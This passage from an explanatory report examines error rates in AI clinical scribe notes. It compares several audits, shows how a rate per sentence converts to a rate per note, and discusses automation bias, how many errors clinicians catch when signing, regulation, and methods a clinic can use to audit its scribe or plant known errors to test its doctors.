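### Why the panel upheld dose errors more often than judgement calls

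The strict instruction did not affect all errors equally. The table shows how often the panel upheld candidates from some of the targeted searches.

| Kind of candidate | Reviewed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Examination recorded without one taking place | 225 | 8.0% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
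| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle the kinds of error at the top by comparing two pieces of text. If the clinician said 1,000 mg and the note lists 500 mg, there is little room for dispute. For an omission, the reviewer must also decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note. For a plan recorded as done, the reviewer must decide how firmly the clinician spoke and how a colleague would read the wording. A reviewer told to dismiss any alleged error that can be defended will find a defence more easily in those cases.

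The share of misplaced-text candidates that reviewers uphold depends heavily on their instructions. In the re-reviewed sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of these candidates, and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Hardly anyone would call a correct fact under the wrong heading a serious error, but most reviewers would move it. Across all kinds of candidate, the highest upheld rate was about eleven times the lowest under the strict panel, but one and a half times under the lenient review.

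The quality of the candidates may explain part of the difference. A search for misplaced text could produce more weak candidates than a search for wrong doses, and the initial importance rating may have filtered some kinds of candidates more thoroughly than others.

Errors of a kind that has a low rate in this table can still be harmful. The panel least often upheld findings about tests or treatment options recorded as done or prescribed, such as "Blood test performed" in the invented call. Yet the study graded 44 of the 46 upheld findings of this kind as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The true number of such errors may be well above the published count.

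### Limits of the census

None of the consultations came from a working clinic. The census covered only outpatient visits in English, while real consultations can be longer and messier, and they cover more specialties. The study also had no patient records, which probably inflated the counts of invented identities and dates. Without them, it could not test what a scribe does when the record and the conversation disagree.

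The researchers also had no clinician-written notes from the same consultations, so the census can't show whether the scribes made more errors than clinicians would have. To find out, someone would have to put clinicians' notes through the same searches and panel.

The count is probably too low for the standard it applies. It omits errors that none of the searches proposed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the first model discarded as unimportant. The panel ran only once, so the study doesn't show how much the total would vary between runs. The researchers generated the notes in June and August 2026 and had no version numbers for the products, which may have changed since.

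The researchers carried out the census at Composo, an evaluation company. Sebastian Fox, the lead author, is its chief executive, and its product scores AI applications against any set of criteria, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. The company focuses particularly on healthcare, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*.

Composo could benefit commercially from evidence that scribes make many errors and that hospitals should question vendors' error rates, but the census did not test or use any Composo product. The researchers released their prompts, the panel's verdicts and the transcript evidence for every finding, but withheld the scribes' names and the text of the notes, citing the products' terms of service. Outsiders can run the same method on other notes, but they can't fully recheck these 565.

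### Four audits with human reviewers

Four other studies relied on people to find the errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared notes with transcripts sentence by sentence. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated draft notes from their own visits. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI scribe's notes with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents acted out consultations using two commercial AI scribes, then looked for errors in the drafts.

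| Study | Evidence available to reviewers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari | Transcript | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Taylor | Own recollection of the visit | Notes with a hallucination | 11.5% |
| Palm | Recording and transcript | AI notes with a hallucination | 31% |
| Biro | Dialogue just read aloud | Notes with any error, including omissions | 70% |
| Fox | Transcript | Notes with any upheld error, including omissions | 31.3% |

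The studies differ in their products, consultations and reviewers, and their rates have different denominators, so these figures don't mean that one scribe is nearly fifty times as accurate as another.

### Counting sentences

Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences in 450 notes. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%.

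The doctors classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). Fabrications made up 43% of all hallucinations. Another 30% were negations of something clinically relevant, and these were also mostly in the plan. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, at 3.45% of transcript sentences, but the doctors considered only 17% of them major.

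The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, most of which tested different instructions and procedures for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the notes from it. That produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine when the model wrote 25 notes directly, following a structured instruction. If each hallucination was in a separate sentence, this method accounts for over a quarter of the 191 hallucinated sentences. Another experiment used notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations than the generated notes but fewer omissions.

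All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their first instructions came from its product. They used the experiments to improve those instructions, so the average does not measure the error rate of a finished scribe.

A rate per sentence also looks much smaller than a rate per note. Let *p* be the chance that a sentence contains a hallucination and *n* the number of sentences in a note. If errors occur independently, then:

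chance of at least one hallucination in the note = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

**Illustrative calculation:** with *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 25, the chance is 1 − 0.9853^25, or about 31%.

At the same rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 14% of ten-sentence notes and 52% of 50-sentence notes would contain at least one unsupported sentence. A scribe that writes longer notes could therefore have a higher rate per note without being less accurate per sentence.

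The calculated 31% matches the census figure and the rate that Palm and colleagues found only by coincidence. The calculation covers only hallucinations and assumes a note length, while the census figure includes omissions and comes from a panel that rejected most candidates.

It also assumes that hallucinations occur independently, which is doubtful because one misunderstanding can affect several sentences. If hallucinations always came in groups of three within the same note, the same 1.47% would affect only about 12% of 25-sentence notes. Biro and colleagues found 127 errors in 44 notes, an average of 2.9 per note. Errors scattered at random at that rate would leave about 94% of notes with at least one, but only 70% had any, which shows that the errors clustered. Reliably converting a rate per sentence into a rate per note therefore requires knowing how the errors were distributed.

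### Counting notes

Taylor and colleagues studied a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, meaning real information from the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person.

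That definition matters when estimating the rate of unsupported statements. If a scribe records a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, the error would be an accidental inclusion because the medication did come up in the conversation, even though the conversation doesn't support the statement. Together, the two categories affect at most 20.8% of notes, and fewer if some notes had both kinds of error.

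About 32% of the notes had at least one problem, close to the 31.3% in the census. But only 5.3% had an error that the physician considered a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. Physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to nine of the 41 hallucinations and seven of the 64 omissions. Asgari and colleagues likewise found that omissions were more common but hallucinations were more often serious.

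Unlike a reviewer with only a transcript, the physicians knew what they had seen and thought during the visit. But they relied on memory, had volunteered to try the scribe, and mostly rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested. The survey could easily have missed errors that sounded plausible.

The census did not compare AI notes with human-written ones, but Palm and colleagues did. They used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, Suki's AI scribe wrote one note and a physician wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians marked whether each note contained hallucinations, without knowing which note was which. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

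The 11-point difference is more informative than either rate because the same reviewers applied the same test to both sets of notes. A fifth of the physicians' notes failed, which suggests either that people often add unsupported details or that the reviewers used a broad definition. We can't tell which from a yes-or-no mark, because it doesn't distinguish one trivial addition from five dangerous ones.

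Only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes. These physicians had not attended the visits, so their notes may differ from those that treating doctors would write. The researchers worked for Suki when they did the study, although the result on hallucinations was unfavourable to Suki's product. The notes date from October 2024, and the paper calls them somewhat outdated.

### Counting errors

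Some studies report each kind of error as a share of all errors. Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts. For each scribe, two residents read every script aloud with a researcher playing the patient, which gave 22 notes per scribe. One scribe made 66 errors and the other made 61, but omissions made up 83% of the first scribe's errors and only 54% of the second's. Additions and wrong information together accounted for 20 of the 127 errors.

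These shares show which types of error are most common, but not how often each type occurs. Suppose a scribe makes ten omissions and ten inventions in a set of notes, so omissions are 50% of its errors. If the developer then prevents eight of the inventions, omissions rise to 83% of the errors, although there are still ten of them.

Even within the census, the figure for omissions depends on the denominator. Omissions make up 23.1% of the upheld findings but occur in 15.4% of the notes. The 15.4% is in the same unit, share of notes, as the 18% from Taylor and colleagues. The 23.1% is a share of findings, as are the 54% and 83% from Biro and colleagues and the roughly three quarters that Anderson and colleagues found across five scribes.

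Omissions make up a much smaller share of the census, mainly because the panel rejected so many of them. Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 of those rejections, and in ten of them the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The panel counted such facts as recorded, but a human reviewer might still call them missing from the section where a colleague would look. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class in the census. Fox and colleagues' companion study showed that automated checks are also poor at finding omissions.

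### Getting a usable rate for one clinic

NHS England tells organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that it sets no standard for calculating this rate. Their searches and panel cost about $530 in model fees for 565 notes, so a hospital could afford to repeat them on its own consultations. The hospital would first need data-protection agreements, because the method sends full transcripts and notes to two AI companies.

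A small test would give only a rough estimate. The confidence interval from the sample of 115 notes was about 20% to 37%, which is too wide to distinguish two scribes whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.

To compare a scribe's notes with its doctors' notes, a hospital should have the same reviewers judge both under the same written instructions. If the reviewers record a verdict for each statement and list omissions separately, the hospital can calculate rates per statement and per note from the same review.

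## Why plausible unsupported findings pass a clinician's review

These error rates are for drafts. An invented finding does no harm if the clinician deletes it before signing, so the risk to the patient depends on how many errors the clinician catches. Fox and colleagues did not measure this in their census, and no published study appears to have measured it for scribe notes in ordinary use. The argument that clinicians miss plausible errors relies on some measurements and a good deal of inference.

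### How an invented finding gets through

Statement 5 in the invented telephone call, "Abdomen soft and non-tender", is a phrase doctors often write after real examinations, so a doctor who skims the draft for anything odd will probably pass over it. Fox and colleagues suspect that clinicians miss invented dates for the same reason. When a patient says "yesterday" and the note gives a calendar date, the precise date looks like careful work. Even their model reviewers, which had the transcript, rated only two of the 44 findings about invented dates as highly important, while 12 were rated critical in a separate grading against a clinical rubric. The census established that scribes write such sentences, but the claim that clinicians miss them is an inference from how the sentences read.

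Clinicians catch unsupported findings mainly by remembering the visit. A doctor who opens the draft as soon as the call ends will remember that nobody examined the patient, but by the end of a clinic may confuse that call with a dozen others. Physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit. Dictated notes can wait longer. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports a median of more than 23 hours between the physician receiving the text and signing it. Neither study compared prompt review with late review, so it is only a reasonable guess that the delay causes physicians to miss more errors.

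Most of what the clinician reads is also correct. At the 1.47% rate that Asgari and colleagues found, a doctor would read about 68 sentences, or two and a half notes of 27 sentences, for each unsupported one. Careful checking nearly always confirms that the sentence was right, which gives the doctor little encouragement to keep checking. Fox and colleagues cite delegates at a workshop run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator, who described a "reliance bias", in which clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. This is the delegates' opinion, but if it is true, reducing a scribe's errors might not make the signed notes more accurate. Suppose a scribe gets four statements in every 100 wrong and the doctor catches three of them. If the developer then halves the errors and the doctor, checking less carefully,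 catches only one of the two, the signed notes still contain one error per 100 statements.

Most of the physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026) described their approach to the AI scribe as "trust but verify", but others admitted that they probably trusted it more than they should. One assumed that it accurately recorded visits held in languages the physician did not speak.

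Checking also uses up time that the scribe is supposed to save. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii through a three-month pilot of Abridge. Among those who used it for at least 60% of their notes, average note time fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment. That saving of about a minute and a half already accounts for whatever reviewing they did. Opening the source of each of 27 sentences for ten seconds would add four and a half minutes, about three times the saving. Savings differ between clinics, and *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) calls the effect on workload real but variable. Nobody has shown that clinicians skip checks to keep the saving, but physicians in the interview study complained that thorough review reduced it.

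### Why an unedited sentence may still be wrong

Clinicians do change drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in California. They coded 713 edited passages, many of which contained more than one kind of change.

| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
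|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Some of these edits look like corrections of serious errors. Clinicians changed a hospitalisation to an emergency department visit, and altered drug names, doses and the side of the body affected. One replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood panel. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", as the doctor in the invented call might do with an overconfident diagnosis.

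But an edit doesn't prove the draft was wrong. The clinician may have added something from the chart or preferred another word. Guo and colleagues had no recordings, so they could not tell such edits from corrections, and they did not check whether the final notes were correct. Because they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, the study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

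A sentence that the clinician leaves unchanged is equally ambiguous. The clinician may have confirmed it, skimmed it, misremembered the visit, or noticed a small error and let it go. In the Hawaiian pilot, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 rated notes needed no editing. Those notes may have had no errors, but the pilot relied on the clinicians' own audits to judge safety, so any error they overlooked would not have been counted.

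The same problem affects any attempt to use editing as a measure of quality. Let *e* be the share of statements in the drafts that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that the clinician catches. Then:

corrections per statement = *e* × *c*

errors left in the signed note, per statement = *e* × (1 − *c*)

If a supplier reports only that its customers make few edits, readers can't tell whether the summaries are accurate or doctors are missing errors. If 1% of statements are wrong at one clinic and the doctors catch them all, they correct 1% of statements. Doctors at another clinic also correct 1% if 5% are wrong and they catch a fifth of the errors, but 4% of the statements in their signed notes are still wrong.

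Surveys also leave out errors that doctors did not notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used a scribe, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. These answers show that many doctors are reading their drafts, but not how many errors they missed.

### When the computer's advice is wrong

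Experiments on other medical tasks have measured how clinicians respond to wrong computer output. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept such output, even against contrary evidence. Sánchez (2026) reviews several of these experiments in *Augmentation or erosion?* and considers one by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest.

In that experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

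| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The evidence needed to reject a wrong suggestion was on the screen throughout, and even the most experienced group gave the right category less than half the time. But the readings had no consequences for patients, and Sánchez points out that the error rate was far higher than in real screening systems. The experiment shows that the effect can be large, but it doesn't give a rate that applies to other tasks.

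*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that experience protected readers more fully. Nine readers assessed brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group supplied only 30 ratings per condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography results suggest they are not.

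Both experiments concern false findings that the software displayed, but a third study in the review bears on omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Like the mammography experiment, this study used far more errors than a clinic would see. Still, it suggests that readers may search less carefully where the software marks nothing. A doctor who reads a tidy plan might similarly not check whether the advice to stop ibuprofen is missing.

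In the experiment closest to reviewing a draft, researchers gave 44 physicians written advice from a language model on six cases. For one group, they planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, although every participant had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

A doctor signing a scribe's note has an advantage over all these participants, having taken part in the conversation it describes. The doctor in the invented call knows, or once knew, that there was no examination, whereas a mammogram is often ambiguous. Wrong notes may therefore be easier to reject than wrong diagnoses, at least while the memory is fresh. It may also matter less than it seems that the note comes from a computer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy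 by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### How many errors review removes

The best evidence that review works is often a single pair of figures, such as O'Kane and colleagues' statement that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who studied 217 notes that American physicians dictated in 2016, with no language model drafting any of the text. Software transcribed the dictation, professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and the physicians then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

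| Version | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91% before the physicians saw the notes, and the physicians then removed about half of what was left. A clinician who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist and has to do both jobs.

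The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicians, because a professional transcriptionist had already missed the errors that reached them. But they also had advantages that a scribe's user lacks, because they had composed every sentence themselves and many recognition errors were conspicuous, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". One error that survived to the signed version was much less conspicuous. A physician had dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", but the sentence still read like an ordinary prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put the words back.

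People whose only task is to find errors also miss some. In a subset of 33 notes, each of the study's two annotators overlooked about a fifth of the errors the other found. Most of these were small slips in ordinary English, but 32 involved clinical information.

### Errors that patients found in 2026

Several errors became public in 2026 because patients read the documents after clinicians had released them. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) retells a case first reported by Australia's ABC. Rebecca Green agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor, which said that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around the kidney. She had never taken them. Green was receiving compensation for a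 workplace injury and feared the letter could affect her claim.

The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not find out how the statement got there and thought it arose in dictation or transcription. Drug use, unlike a normal abdomen, is an unusual finding that should have stood out to anyone who read the letter closely, so its plausibility is unlikely to explain why it was missed. It seems more likely that the letter was reviewed in haste, after memory of the visit had faded, or not at all.

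Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, collected similar errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Healthwatch's August warning, which the Guardian had published. One scribe dropped the first word of the result "null demyelination", so the patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

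These cases show that errors reach patients, but not how often, and they over-represent errors that patients can recognise. Green could recognise the error because she knew what she had taken. A patient who reads "Abdomen soft and non-tender" after a telephone call could also object, if they knew the phrase meant that someone had pressed on their abdomen. Few patients could tell that a scribe had halved a dose unless they remembered the original instruction.

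### How far the rules rely on the signature

Regulators rely heavily on the signing clinician to keep these errors out of the record. According to Fox and colleagues, the MHRA in Great Britain does not treat a scribe as a medical device when it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and that conclusion depends on the review. Stanciuc notes that these tools therefore fall outside the system that would test their safety and effectiveness before use. In August 2026, 27 scribes were in use across the health service in England.

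NHS England holds the user accountable for the note. It also expects organisations to audit their clinical documentation continuously and asks them to obtain the supplier's error rate, but an MHRA workshop recorded that there were no established standards for benchmarking these products.

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, treats software as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes clinical conversations. Statement 3 in the invented draft, "Likely ibuprofen-related gastritis", appears to be such a diagnosis, since the doctor never named one. It is less clear whether an occasional inferred diagnosis would make the whole product a medical device.

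The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found few independent studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools are. It reported that policymakers need more information about the tools' performance before they can set the right level of oversight. In August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration was accepting comments on its discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices.

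Britain's position relies partly on clinical review to justify lighter regulation. It would be stronger with evidence of how many errors that review catches, but none of the positions Fox and colleagues describe calls for a supplier or hospital to produce it.

### Reading the riskiest statements first

A doctor with a minute to spare should not spend it evenly over the note. Fox and colleagues recommend close attention to five things:

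- **Allergies and medicines:** whether the drugs and doses match what the speakers said, and whether anyone established the allergy status.
- **Examination:** whether this consultation could have included the examination in the note.
- **Identity:** whether the name and sex come from the record or the conversation.
- **Diagnosis:** whether the note includes the diagnosis that the clinician gave the patient.
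- **Plans:** whether the note records a proposed test or treatment as already done.

In the invented draft, this would direct the doctor to statements 3 to 7, which include every statement that the conversation contradicts or doesn't support. The diagnosis check needs to catch added diagnoses as well as dropped ones, since the scribe added one in that draft.

Guo and colleagues propose a similar routine based on what clinicians edited. It covers drug names and doses, details of tests and procedures, patient identifiers, and the certainty of diagnoses, but not examination findings. The scribes may have drafted few of these, since only 18 of the 314 note sections in the sample were physical examinations. But a list based on edits also underrates errors that clinicians don't notice, and invented examinations were one of the main kinds of error in the census.

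### Auditing signed notes against recordings

A clinic has to look at signed notes to learn what its own doctors miss. Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate drafts from memory, but an auditor with the recording could catch errors those physicians missed. The auditor should compare the recording, the draft and the signed note, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictation. This shows which errors the scribe introduced, which ones the doctor removed and which the doctor added. Before counting an examination finding as an error, the auditor should ask whether the doctor examined the patient without saying the finding aloud.

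The clinic has to choose its sample before the recordings are deleted. In the pilot that Harvey and colleagues describe, the supplier deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. A sample with no serious errors also doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If a share *p* of signed notes contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen notes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so finding no serious errors in 100 notes is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

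### Planting known errors

An audit finds real errors but may need many notes to find enough of them. Planting errors measures the catch rate directly, because the clinic knows where each one is. The safest material is a simulated consultation, so that no false finding can enter a patient's record:

1. The clinician holds a consultation with an actor, which gives them a memory of the visit to rely on.
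2. Someone corrects the scribe's draft against the recording and then inserts an error, such as a normal examination that never took place or a planned test recorded as done.
3. The clinician receives the draft after the usual delay, among other drafts without planted errors, and signs it.
4. The clinic counts the planted errors that remain and any correct statements that the clinician deleted.

The errors need to be plausible and rare. If nearly a third of the drafts are wrong, as the suggestions were in the mammography experiment, clinicians may check more carefully than they would in practice. Knowing that the clinic is testing them could have the same effect.

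A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often doctors catch errors. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. Both intervals assume that each error is an independent test.

The catch rate for planted errors can also be used with ordinary editing data to estimate how many errors remain in signed notes. If an audit confirms that doctors correct six real errors per 100 notes and their catch rate is 60%, the drafts contained about ten errors per 100 notes, and about four remain after signing. This estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, so a test that uses absurd drug names will make the signed notes look safer than they are.
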